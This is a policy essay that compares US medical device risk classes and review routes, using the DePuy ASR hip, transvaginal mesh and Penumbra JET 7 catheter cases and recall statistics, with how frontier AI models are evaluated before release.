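# Deciding which AI capabilities need independent review before release: lessons from medical device classification

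## How medical devices are classified and how AI models are reviewed today

Medical device regulators sort products by risk, and a product's risk class determines how much outside scrutiny it gets before sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run such a system since Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. A company can usually start selling a tongue depressor without showing the agency any evidence, but the maker of an implantable pacemaker must first submit clinical data and get the agency's approval. Most products that FDA staff examine take a middle route, in which the maker compares the product with one already on the market, and some devices that took this route later injured many people.

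Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, face a similar sorting problem. There is no settled way to decide which models, or which capabilities of a model, an outsider must examine before release and which the developer can test alone. Developers now test their own models before release, and outsiders also examine some of them, mostly because the developer agreed to it. A rule that decides which cases need outside review is a routing rule. The device classes are one example, with fifty years of results.

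### The three device classes

Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, a device's class depends on both how badly it could hurt someone and how much regulators know about it.

A device belongs in class I when "general controls" are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. These controls require nearly every maker to register its premises, list the product, label it honestly, report injuries and follow manufacturing quality rules. A device belongs in class II when general controls are not enough but regulators understand the device type well enough to write "special controls" for it, such as performance standards, patient registries or guidelines on test data. Class III has two conditions. Regulators must have too little information to tell whether general or special controls would suffice, and the device must support life, matter substantially in preventing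 impairment of health, or present "a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury".

A device can be quite dangerous and still be in class II if its dangers are familiar enough to write rules against. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples of class II devices: powered wheelchairs and the nails that surgeons use to hold a broken shinbone. A poorly understood device can go into class I if nobody sells it for life support or another important protective use and it presents no potential unreasonable risk. A device goes into class III only when it is poorly understood and the stakes are high. Classifying AI capabilities this way would be more useful than ranking them by harm alone.

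The FDA assigns a class to each type of device, not to each product. Its *Classify Your Medical Device* lists about 1,700 types. A device's type depends heavily on its intended use, so a scalpel for cutting tissue and one for making incisions in the cornea may be different types. Small changes in technology matter too. *How is My Medical Device Classified?*, a set of FDA training slides by Piermatteo, lists several products under one stethoscope regulation. A manual stethoscope is class I and needs no submission to the agency, an electronic stethoscope is class II and needs a submission, and a lung sound monitor is class II but needs no submission. The slides put 35% of devices in class I, 53% in class II and 9% in class III, with the rest unclassified.

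### What each route asks the maker to prove

Exemption is the lightest route. Most class I devices and some class II devices are exempt from any submission before sale, according to the FDA's *Class I and Class II Device Exemptions*. Sources disagree on the exempt share of class I, which Piermatteo puts at 93% and the FDA's classification page at 74%. Makers of exempt devices must still follow the general controls, unless the regulation for that type of device waives some of them. The exemption covers only devices whose characteristics already exist, or were reasonably foreseeable, among products on sale within the type. If a device goes beyond those characteristics, its maker has to file a submission.

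The route for most class II devices is 510(k) clearance, which takes its name from a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Here the maker picks a predicate, an earlier device to compare the new one with, and shows "substantial equivalence" to it. The legal test has two parts:

- The new device has the same intended use as the predicate.
- It has the same technological characteristics. If they differ, the maker's data must show that the device is as safe and effective as one legally on the market, and the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

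According to the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, the maker cannot sell the device until the agency sends a letter agreeing that it is equivalent. Dubin and colleagues write that 510(k) applications often rely on bench tests and descriptive analysis, with no clinical trial.

Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles (2024), in *Harmonizing Safety and Speed*, write that a predicate can be a device on sale before 28 May 1976, a device that the FDA has moved down from class III, or a device that itself came through 510(k). Because of that last category, a new device can use a predicate from ten years ago, which used an older one, and so on back to a product from before 1976 that nobody had to test clinically. Each maker has to show that its device matches the predicate, but not that it is safe in its own right.

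The FDA acknowledges in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* that the 510(k) standard is comparative, but maintains that principles of safety and effectiveness underlie every decision. It adds that the average submission has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages. The US Supreme Court, in a 1996 case that Zhalechian and colleagues quote, concluded that the process is "focused on equivalence, not safety". These positions are closer than they sound, because a thousand-page submission can document the comparison thoroughly and still leave the older device's safety unexamined.

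Under premarket approval (PMA), the route for most class III devices, the maker cannot rely on a predicate and must supply valid scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective for its intended use. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* says an application usually contains laboratory studies of matters such as toxicology, wear and shelf life, and clinical investigations that report adverse reactions, device failures and data from every subject. PMA is stricter than 510(k), but not uniformly strict. Dubin and colleagues cite a finding by Dhruva and others that only 27% of the studies behind approvals of heart and blood-vessel devices were randomised and 14% were blinded in any way. Some class III devices can also still reach the market through 510(k), because they are new versions of types that date from before 1976 and for which the FDA has never called for PMA applications.

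On both routes, the maker supplies the test data and FDA staff judge them. The maker pays the agency a fee, which does not affect the decision, and cannot choose its reviewer. As a partial exception, makers of 670 types of device can send their 510(k) to one of 12 outside organisations accredited by the FDA, which may charge for the review. The FDA still makes the final decision and has 30 days to make it.

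### Devices with no predicate

When there is no suitable existing device to compare a new device with, the law automatically puts the new device in class III, even if nobody has found it to be dangerous.

That default is cautious, and for a while it held back harmless inventions along with risky ones. In 1997 Congress created the De Novo request, which lets a maker ask the FDA to put a new type of device into class I or II. The process worked badly at first because a maker had to file a 510(k) that both sides knew would fail, wait for the rejection, and only then ask for the lower class. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Facilitating Medical Device Innovation* records that the FDA received only 119 of these petitions between 1998 and 2009, and that approvals took more than 250 days on average in every year from 2005 to 2009. Since July 2012 makers have been able to apply directly, according to the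 FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries*.

In a De Novo request, the maker must show that general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that probable benefits outweigh probable risks. A maker that wants class II also drafts the special controls it thinks should apply. The statute gives the FDA 120 days to decide, but the agency's own goal is 150 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to answer questions. The FDA can refuse a request just because the data are insufficient, according to its *De Novo Classification Request*, so uncertainty counts against the applicant. If the FDA refuses, the device stays in class III and off the market.

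When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it classifies the whole device type, and competitors can then use the device as a predicate in their own 510(k) submissions. The first decision about a new type therefore deserves more care than any later one, because it sets what later devices have to match.

### How many devices take each route

From 2008 to 2017, the FDA cleared an average of 2,825 devices a year by 510(k) and approved 31 a year by PMA, according to Dubin and colleagues. About one in ninety went through PMA, the strict route. The count excludes exempt devices, which need neither kind of application, and supplements, which makers file to change a device that already has a PMA. The split was similar in 2022, when the FDA cleared more than 3,000 devices by 510(k) and fewer than 200 came through PMA, De Novo and a small humanitarian route combined, according to Zhalechian and colleagues.

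The FDA defends the imbalance partly by arguing that giving a device more review than it needs delays patients' access and takes reviewers away from high-risk and novel products. That argument is reasonable as long as the FDA classifies devices correctly.

Researchers who want to know whether devices are classified correctly mostly look at recalls. In the FDA's usage, a recall is any action a company takes to correct or remove a device that breaks a law the agency enforces. The correction may be a new label or an adjusted setting, and a recalled implant does not always have to be taken out. The FDA also sorts recalls into three classes by danger, but the numbering is reversed, so class I covers the safest devices and the most serious recalls. According to the FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*, a class I recall involves a reasonable chance of serious health problems or death. A class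 II recall involves temporary or reversible harm, or a slight chance of serious harm, and a class III recall covers products unlikely to cause any injury.

### Who tests a frontier model before release

The FDA reviews some AI because its authority covers software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorised AI-enabled devices, most of them cleared through the 510(k) process. As of June 2026, none of them appeared to use generative AI. The FDA does not review a general-purpose model unless its developer offers it for a medical purpose.

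The company that builds such a model is also its main tester. In an internal evaluation, the company's staff measure what the model can do, such as whether it could help with a cyberattack, and how it behaves. The company then decides whether the results allow a release, and no outside party judges them.

Many developers also bring in outside evaluators. The developer chooses them, either pays them or gives them free access to the model, and decides how much time they have and what they may see.

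The remaining group is government institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. They are publicly funded and generally test models whose developers have agreed to take part. The American institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, so it is hard for outsiders to judge what a test under the framework is worth. CAISSI's independence from politics is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

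Auditors are about to join these testers, but they may do a different job. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, while an audit checks whether a company followed stated rules. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies will choose and pay the auditors. The headline's phrase "monitor model safety" could mean either testing or auditing. If the auditors work only from control standards, they could truthfully report that a company followed all its written procedures, even where a procedure called for a weak test. The FDA separates audits from product review. Its inspectors audit factories for compliance with quality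 rules, and a maker that passes still has to get its class III device through PMA.

### Matching device routes to AI review

A public commenter suggested risk classes for AI similar to those for medical devices to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department. NTIA discussed the idea in *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024). It thought that a notification system like 510(k) could be instructive for AI systems of limited risk, but warned that such a system would probably burden developers and slow them down.

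The 510(k) route is a light form of outside review. FDA staff read the maker's submission and can refuse it, and the maker cannot sell the device until they agree. So it differs from a developer testing its own AI model, though the two are easy to confuse because 510(k) is the light route.

| Device route | Who judges the evidence before sale | Closest equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Nobody outside the maker | Internal evaluation |
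| 510(k) | The FDA, by comparison with a predicate | An outsider compares the model with one already reviewed, and can hold up release |
| De Novo | The FDA, for a new type of device | An outsider decides that a new capability is safe enough for lighter review |
| PMA | The FDA, on evidence about the device itself | An outsider examines the model in full, and can refuse release |

Today's voluntary tests of AI models are not equivalent to 510(k), De Novo or PMA review, because an evaluator the developer invited has no power to delay a release. Injuries from 510(k) devices are therefore evidence of how light outside review fails, but only indirect evidence of what happens without outside review.

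Internal evaluation by frontier AI developers resembles the treatment of exempt class I devices in the US, or self-declaration in Europe, which has its own device classes. Under self-declaration, the maker of most class I devices signs a statement that the product meets the legal requirements, and no outside body checks it before sale. Even this comparison overstates the oversight of AI models. Congress or the FDA exempts a type of device after judging its risk to be low, and a product loses the exemption if it differs too much from that type. Frontier developers rely on internal evaluation for models that are new by design, and no regulator has first judged the risk to be low. Under US device rules, a product that new would start in class III.

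## Devices that failed after light review

Researchers have traced a metal hip made by DePuy, a large family of surgical meshes, and a stroke catheter made by Penumbra back through the predicates that brought them onto the US market. All three products caused harm, and the FDA had cleared all of them by 510(k), each for a different reason. The hip was a class III device and would have needed PMA but for an exception dating from 1976. The meshes were class II, and their makers took a product that surgeons knew from hernia repair and applied it to another part of the body. The catheter, also class II, was the latest version in a long series of small design changes.

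### Why some class III devices never faced PMA

Many devices were already on sale when Congress passed the 1976 law, and Congress let them stay on the market while the FDA worked through them. Even a type of device that the agency put in class III could stay on the lighter route until the agency issued an order requiring PMA applications, according to the FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016).

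The age of a device type therefore mattered as much as its danger. A risky implant needed only a comparison if it had a predecessor from 1970, even though an equally risky implant without a predecessor needed its own evidence.

Congress meant the arrangement to be temporary, and in 1990 it told the FDA to set a schedule for ending it. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) reports that 19 types of class III device were still on the 510(k) route in December 2012. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticised the delay almost four years earlier. In *Medical Devices* (2009), GAO urged the FDA to make sure that high-risk types went through its most stringent review. FDA officials agreed that the work was important but gave no date for finishing it, according to the consumer group Public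 Citizen.

The FDA could put off calling for premarket approval (PMA) applications without consequence to itself. Until 2012 it had to write a full regulation for each call, and if it did nothing, devices could still use the lighter route. Anyone who sets up a provisional light route for AI models should give it an expiry date, so that the route closes if the regulator delays.

### The DePuy ASR XL hip

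In a total hip replacement, a surgeon fixes a stem with a ball on top into the thighbone and a cup into the pelvis. The ball is usually metal, and the cup usually has a plastic lining. The plastic wears, and the debris can loosen the implant. Manufacturers therefore returned to an older design, a metal ball in a metal cup, which they hoped would last longer in younger, more active patients.

The FDA had already decided that it knew too little about such hips. In 1982 an expert panel thought performance standards would control the risks well enough for class II, but the agency chose class III in 1987. In 2001 another panel considered moving the hips down to class II and voted five to two against. The panel found that patient follow-up was inadequate and that nobody had validated the laboratory wear tests, according to the FDA's proposed order in the Federal Register (2013). The effects of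 the hips' unusually small metal particles on the body were also unknown. The FDA accepted the panel's advice but did not call for PMA applications, so makers could keep using 510(k).

In August 2005, the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR hip after the company argued that it resembled earlier devices in design, material and intended use. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) lists these predicates as two metal-on-metal hip systems, one of them DePuy's own, and a set of DePuy adapter sleeves. In July 2008, the agency cleared larger sizes under the name ASR XL, 86 days after receiving the submission. DePuy cited seven predicates this time, including the 2005 hip, and wrote in its summary that "a modification is simply being made to add additional cup sizes" (reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics in *DePuy ASR XL Modular Acetabular Cup System*). According to Ardaugh and colleagues, DePuy obtained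 the 2008 clearance without a clinical study.

DePuy could match the ASR XL's porous surface, metal-on-metal bearing and large head to different earlier products, instead of finding one hip that resembled the whole device. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". No earlier device had combined all three features, according to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed* (2013), an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. A developer could do much the same with an AI model by matching its coding ability to one older model and its knowledge of chemistry to another.

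Ardaugh and colleagues traced the predicates back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The chain ended with the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash, three hip implants from before 1976. Their makers had long since discontinued all three because patients who received them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hip implants.

Those failures did not count against the ASR XL. A device stops being a valid predicate only if the FDA formally removes it from the market or a court rules against it, not if its maker chooses to stop selling it. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said in 2012 that the law required the agency to accept such predicates, RAPS reported. He wanted Congress to close the loophole.

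In patients, the two metal surfaces wore against each other and shed fine particles of cobalt and chromium, which could inflame and destroy the tissue around the joint. Some patients had unexplained pain, while others felt nothing even though the hip was failing. The usual remedy was revision surgery to replace the implant. The FDA acknowledged in the Federal Register that laboratory tests of metal-on-metal bearings could underestimate wear in patients tenfold, so even a diligent reviewer of DePuy's bench data could have found nothing wrong.

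The first warnings came from Australia, where a national registry tracks how many joint replacements need revision. *Framing the failure of medical implants* dates the registry's first report of high revision rates for ASR hips to 2007, a year before the FDA cleared the larger sizes. Ardaugh and colleagues date its first report on the ASR XL to September 2008, two months after that clearance. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". It recalled the hip worldwide in 2010, after the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients had needed revision within five years. That was more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. Ardaugh and colleagues wrote that thousands of Americans were living with the consequences.

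The worldwide recall came five years after the first US clearance, and the FDA took longer still to change the review route. In May 2011 it ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study patients who already had them, including the metal levels in their blood. In January 2013 it proposed requiring PMA. It made the order final in February 2016, with applications due by 18 May, almost exactly 40 years after the temporary exception began.

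### Transvaginal mesh

In pelvic organ prolapse, the bladder, uterus or bowel drops out of position and presses against the vaginal wall. Surgeons in the United States perform about 300,000 operations for it a year, according to *The Role of Vaginal Mesh Procedures in Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery*, and 6% to 29% of the women who have surgery need another operation because the prolapse returns. Surgeons hoped to lower that figure by reinforcing the repair with synthetic mesh inserted through the vagina.

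In *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017) used the FDA's databases to trace the clearance of 61 devices back to two predicates, Mersilene and the ProteGen sling. Surgeons had used Mersilene, a polyester mesh, for hernias since 1954, and the FDA cleared it in 1985. The FDA cleared ProteGen in 1996 with Mersilene as a predicate. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* notes that nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor.

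ProteGen left the market after complications rose, but companies kept basing new products on it. Most of the later meshes were made of polypropylene rather than ProteGen's polyester.

A 510(k) submission has to show that a device has the same intended use as its predicate. A hernia mesh could serve as the predicate for a vaginal implant only if that use was described broadly, for example as reinforcing weak tissue, which covers both hernia and prolapse. But the vaginal wall is thin and surgeons were inserting the mesh through it. Some of the harms that followed were due to that location, such as mesh wearing through into the vagina.

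In its 1999 guidance on mesh submissions, the FDA asked makers for the force needed to pull the material apart and to burst it. It did not ask how the mesh behaved under repeated loading, according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, and researchers at the time knew little about what mechanical properties a pelvic mesh should have. The makers were therefore measuring strength without a good idea of how strong or flexible the mesh should be.

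Heneghan and colleagues found no clinical trial in the submissions for any of the 61 devices. Researchers later ran randomised trials of some meshes, publishing the first trial of each a median of five years after clearance, and in one case 14 years after. Johnson & Johnson began selling its Prolift mesh in 2005, three years before the FDA cleared it, according to a Bloomberg report that Heneghan and colleagues cite. Heneghan was an expert witness in a device lawsuit at the time, but anyone can check the family tree against the FDA's public files. The tree probably misses some products, which would make the true number of devices larger.

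The FDA cleared the first mesh made specifically for prolapse in 2001, and about 100 synthetic meshes followed. No registry tracked outcomes, so the harm became known through individual reports of infections, perforated organs and mesh erosion. The agency issued its first warning in October 2008, after receiving more than 1,000 reports of serious side effects, and a firmer one in July 2011. *The international discussion and the new regulations concerning transvaginal mesh implants* reports that by the second warning, the agency had reviewed 15 years of published studies and concluded that mesh did not improve symptoms or quality of life more than conventional repair did.

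Nobody has a good count of the women injured by transvaginal mesh. Reports to the FDA undercount them, and the number of lawsuits is not a count of injuries. *Transvaginal mesh failure* (Heneghan, Aronson and colleagues, 2017) puts the number of lawsuits under way at more than 100,000. That figure includes women who received mesh for urinary incontinence, for which the evidence is more reassuring.

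In 2011 Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to ban and recall prolapse mesh, and the agency refused in 2014, according to the group's health research director, Michael Carome. The FDA chose instead to ask for the missing evidence. In 2012 it sent makers 119 orders to run safety studies on meshes they were already selling. Heneghan and colleagues checked the results in March 2017:

- For 79 of the orders, the maker stopped selling the mesh.
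- For another 26, the maker dropped the use that the FDA was asking about.
- Eleven orders led to studies, seven in all, and only one of these was a randomised trial. None had reported any outcomes.

A company might abandon a mesh because it expected bad results or because the product no longer earned enough to pay for a study. Either way, women who already had the implant, which is meant to last for life, never got the evidence. If a regulator waits until after release to demand evidence, the developer may withdraw the product rather than study it. In January 2016, 15 years after clearing the first prolapse mesh, the FDA moved these devices to class III and required premarket approval (PMA).

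### The Penumbra JET 7 catheter

Penumbra's JET 7 catheter with Xtra Flex Technology was a thin tube that a doctor could thread through the blood vessels to suck out a clot blocking an artery in the brain. The FDA treated it as a class II device. Kadakia, Krumholz and colleagues traced its history in a medical journal, and Schneider (2021) summarises their findings in *Experts: Penumbra recall highlights 'device creep'*.

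Penumbra's first clot-removal system reached the market in 2007. It was the second mechanical device that the FDA had authorised for this kind of stroke. Its predicate was the first, Concentric Medical's Merci Retriever, which had also been cleared through 510(k). Unlike the mesh makers, Penumbra had tested its system in people. The trial had 125 participants but no comparison group, so it could not show whether they would have done better with another treatment.

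Over the next decade the FDA cleared 12 more Penumbra devices, with earlier versions as predicates. Only one of these clearances was based on new data from patients. Six cited new animal data, and the rest cited only bench tests and checks that the materials were compatible with the body. For the JET 7, Penumbra relied on a review of published literature and on animal data it already had. Kadakia and colleagues call this pattern "device creep", in which each change looks minor compared with the last version, but together the changes can alter how the device behaves. The changes to the JET 7 looked harmless in bench tests, but safety concerns appeared once doctors used it in patients.

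Penumbra recalled the catheter in December 2020, just over a year after clearance. The recall was class I, the most serious kind. By then the FDA had received more than 200 reports of adverse events, including 14 deaths. Those figures are hard to interpret. Doctors and patients report voluntarily, often months late and without a product number, so the true total is probably higher. But many people with a severe stroke die regardless of treatment, so a report of a death does not prove that the catheter caused it. The reports also omit the total number of patients treated, so they cannot be used alone to calculate a rate.

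The harm surfaced much sooner than with the hip or the mesh, though not because the FDA was looking for it. Schneider writes that activist investors drew attention to it by publicising reports of injuries and deaths. The recall covered only the Xtra Flex version, and *Technical note and first results on JET 7 thromboaspiration device* reports that doctors elsewhere continued to use the JET 7 with a standard tip.

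### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reviewed the 510(k) route in 2011, nine years before the JET 7 recall. It concluded that equivalence to a predicate is "insufficient for demonstrating safety and efficacy", in the words of a later study quoted by RAPS (2023). Its main objection was that nobody had assessed many of the original predicates. It advised the FDA to replace the route with a new system rather than repair it.

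The FDA kept the 510(k) route, as the device industry wanted. In 2018 the agency announced plans to strengthen and modernise it, but only Congress could make a larger change, according to RAPS.

The FDA's defence that safety underlies every decision describes its reviewers fairly, since they can ask for more data when a new device differs from its predicate. But the defence does not answer the institute's objection, because reviewers had to accept the three discontinued hips as a starting point whatever they thought of them. The route clears nearly 3,000 devices a year, and three notorious failures are not enough to show how often it lets a dangerous one through.

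### Whether stricter review would have caught the harm

The hip case is close to a natural experiment. DePuy also made a resurfacing version of the ASR, which capped the top of the thighbone instead of replacing it and used the same metal-on-metal bearing. The FDA considered resurfacing a new technique with no suitable predicate, so it required PMA for that version. In August 2009 the agency told DePuy that its data did not show the device to be safe and effective, and the device never went on sale in the United States. By then, the total hip with the same bearing had been on sale there for four years. The comparison is imperfect because the Australian registry had been reporting problems for two years by 2009, and reviewers in 2005 would not have had that information.

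A trial before clearance could also have exposed the problem, if it had run long enough. If 200 patients had received the ASR XL and another 200 an ordinary hip, the five-year rates in the registry for England and Wales imply that about 26 patients in the ASR group would have needed revision, against about 6 in the other group. A gap that wide would be unlikely to arise by chance. After one year, both groups would have had far fewer revisions, and a trial of this size might have missed the difference. The Australian registry was able to detect a high rate after only nine months because it could compare the ASR with every other conventional total hip in the country.

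Mesh is a clearer case, because researchers eventually ran the trials. *Surgical Updates in the Treatment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* describes a trial in which surgeons treated 389 women with either mesh or stitches alone. After a year, the repair had succeeded in 61% of the mesh group and 35% of the stitches group, but the mesh group had more bleeding and more bladder perforations. A 2016 review of the trials found that women with mesh were 2.4 times as likely to need further surgery for some pelvic floor disorder, largely because 8% needed an operation for exposed mesh. A trial of a few hundred women before sale would have revealed both this risk and the benefit. Reviewers would still have had to weigh the two, but surgeons and patients would have known about both.

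Stricter review might not have caught the fault in the JET 7. Penumbra's 2007 trial had 125 participants, and a PMA trial for a new version might not have been much larger. If a fault harms one patient in 100, a trial of that size has about a 28% chance (0.99^125) of including no case at all. If it harms one in 500, the chance is about 78%. Even if a patient in the trial had died, the investigators might well have attributed the death to the stroke. A bench test that imitated what doctors actually do with the catheter, along with a registry to catch what the test missed, would probably have been more useful than a small trial.

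Even PMA does not guarantee a good trial. Redberg, who helped trace the hip's ancestry, told UCSF (2013) that she wanted regulators to require randomised trials as well. A later study by Mooghali and colleagues, reported by RAPS, found no consistent link between the evidence for high-risk devices before sale and serious recalls afterwards. Stricter review helps most when the harm is common enough to show up in a trial and the trial measures it.

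| | ASR XL hip | Transvaginal mesh | JET 7 catheter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old predicate | Three pre-1976 hips that their makers had discontinued | A hernia mesh, and a sling that left the market after complications | A chain of earlier Penumbra devices, starting from the Merci Retriever |
| New material or use | A combination of features that no earlier hip had | A new part of the body, and later a new plastic | A changed catheter design, for the same use |
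| Testing for the harm that occurred | No clinical study; bench tests could understate wear tenfold | No clinical trials; bench tests measured strength, not erosion | Older animal data and a literature review |
| Detection | Five years from first clearance to worldwide recall; foreign registries raised the alarm | Seven years from the first prolapse mesh to the first FDA warning | Just over a year; investors publicised the reports |
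| Would stricter review have caught it? | Probably, with a trial lasting several years | Very likely, with a one-year trial | Uncertain; a small trial could have missed it |

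## What recall statistics can and cannot show

The histories of the hip, the mesh and the catheter explain how a dangerous product can get through light review, but not whether light review makes dangerous products more common. Researchers usually try to answer that question by counting recalls. In the best-known count, *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined how products reached the market in 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009, all involving products that the FDA thought could cause serious health problems or death. Eighty (71%) had come through 510(k) and 21 (19%) through PMA, while 8 (7%) were exempt. The other four were counterfeits and similar products that had bypassed the FDA.

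The 71% figure is close to the share MedTech Dive reported for heart devices with class I recalls between 2013 and 2022. It doesn't account for how many devices each route puts on the market, so it doesn't by itself show that 510(k) devices are more dangerous than PMA devices, though many readers take it as evidence that they are.

### The missing denominator

If strict review made no difference and every device had the same chance of a serious recall, 510(k) devices would still account for about 99% of serious recalls, because they are about 99% of the devices that the FDA clears or approves. In the 2011 count, their share was only 79% (80 of 101), even with exempt and counterfeit products excluded. PMA devices therefore had far more than their share of serious recalls.

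According to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, the FDA cleared about 12,100 devices by 510(k) between 2003 and 2007 and approved about 170 original PMA applications. Dividing the 80 and 21 recalls by those totals gives rough rates of 0.7% for 510(k) and 12% for PMA. Neither rate is reliable, because the recalls and authorizations cover different years and many of the recalled devices were older, but only a very large error would reverse their order.

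Dubin and colleagues did the calculation properly by listing every device that the FDA cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017 and tracking recalls of those devices to the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Share of all devices with a class I recall | 93% | 7% |

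Of the devices with a class I recall, 93% came through the light route, but a device from the strict route was nearly seven times as likely to have such a recall.

Devices from 2008 had more time to be recalled than devices from 2017. To allow for this, Dubin and colleagues also compared hazards, meaning the rate at which devices not yet recalled have their first recall. The hazard for PMA devices was 2.74 times that for 510(k) devices for any recall, and 7.30 times for class I recalls. The second ratio is based on only 16 PMA devices, but the lower bound of its 95% confidence interval is still 4.39. The estimated chance of a class I recall within nine years was 5.8% for a PMA device and 0.9% for a 510(k) device.

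These ratios depend heavily on what counts as one device. A maker that significantly changes a 510(k) device must file a new 510(k), which is counted as another device. A PMA supplement doesn't add to the count, because the FDA treats it as part of the original device. Dubin and colleagues describe an earlier study by Somberg and others that counted nearly 6,000 PMA devices in nine years, probably because it included supplements. That study found 510(k) devices twice as likely as PMA devices to have a high-risk recall. Dividing Dubin's 16 recalled PMA devices by 6,000 instead of 310 gives 0.3%, well below the 510(k) rate. Anyone who publishes failure rates for AI models will first have to decide whether to count an updated model as a new one.

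### The argument that needs no denominator

The dispute over denominators reached the US Senate in April 2011. Ralph Hall, a law professor, testified that 19,873 submissions had led to only 89 class I recalls, a rate of 0.45%. In his *Written Statement* (2011), he disclosed that a private foundation had funded the research and that he also advised a coalition on 510(k) and ran a small device company.

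Zuckerman replied at the same hearing, in the *Written Statement of Diana Zuckerman, PhD* (2011), that Hall's denominator was too large. It included submissions the FDA had never cleared, products never sold in the United States, and recent devices that had not had time to fail. She was right that this made Hall's figure too low, and the nine-year figure from Dubin and colleagues is about twice as high. But PMA devices also need time to fail, so correcting for that time does not make the 510(k) route look worse relative to PMA.

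Her other argument is harder to answer. She asked why the FDA, having decided that a device can kill people when it fails, had not considered it high-risk when choosing the review route. A defibrillator's failure to fire, for example, is predictable. On this view, each serious recall of a 510(k) device may mean that the FDA chose the wrong route for it, no matter how many other devices cause no problems.

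Hall answered that a device's class and a recall's class measure different things. A tongue depressor is a low-risk device, but if deadly bacteria contaminate a batch, the FDA will rate the recall class I. This is a fair objection to treating all 80 recalls as sorting errors, but it does not apply to the defibrillator. Hall's own data support Zuckerman on that point, since automatic external defibrillators and infusion pumps accounted for 28% of the class I recalls he studied. At least 13 of the 80 devices were class III and had been on the lighter route only because of the 1976 exception.

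Reading recalls one by one can therefore reveal device types that the FDA misclassified, even though the total number of recalls cannot show which review route is safer. The same method would work for AI incidents. For each serious failure of a model assigned to developer-only testing, a regulator could ask whether that kind of failure was predictable at the time of the assignment.

### Riskier devices take the stricter route

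The higher recall rate of PMA devices does not show that strict review is useless. The FDA sends devices to PMA because their failure could kill someone, and that danger also affects how often they are recalled. Statisticians call this confounding. Intensive care units similarly have higher death rates than ordinary wards because their patients are sicker to begin with.

Among 510(k) devices, those in higher-risk categories had much higher odds of recall. *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (Maisel, 2011) compared 510(k) devices that had been recalled with those that had not. Life-sustaining devices made up 8.5% of the recalled devices and 3.2% of the others, so their odds of recall were about 2.8 times those of other devices. Class III devices still on the 510(k) route made up 5.6% of the recalled devices and 1.7% of the others, so their odds were about 3.4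 times those of other devices.

These ratios are as large as the 2.74 that Dubin and colleagues found between the two routes. The figures cover different years and use different measures, so they can't be compared directly, but a difference in risk class of this size could explain the whole gap in ordinary recalls. It might not explain the larger gap in class I recalls. Part of that gap comes from the rating system, because the same loose wire is more likely to be rated class I in a pacemaker than in a wheelchair.

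Recall rates also vary between kinds of device cleared through the same route. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* reports a rate of 6.2% for plastic surgery devices cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2023, and 11.4% for all other 510(k) devices. Within plastic surgery, the rate was 4.1% for lasers and similar equipment and 14.6% for implants and fixation devices.

Recall statistics do not show what may be the main benefit of strict review. A device that fails PMA never goes on sale in the United States, so it can't be recalled there. About 22% of the original PMA applications from 2003 to 2007, or nearly 50, did not lead to approval. DePuy's resurfacing hip also never got PMA approval.

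### Recalls among PMA devices

If better evidence before sale makes devices safer, the effect might show up within the strict route, where the quality of the evidence varies. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) followed 193 devices that the FDA approved by PMA between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 68 (35.2%) had been subject to a serious recall, and 20 (10.4%) to at least one class I recall.

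Few features predicted which devices would have a class I recall. Craven's summary for RAPS lists the exceptions, which again include how dangerous the device is. Of the devices that support or sustain life, 23.3% had a class I recall, compared with 4.5% of the rest. The design of the pivotal study, the main trial behind an approval, also predicted recalls. Class I recalls followed 33.3% of approvals based on a single group of patients with no comparison group, and 6.3% of those based on a trial that treated two or more groups at the same time.

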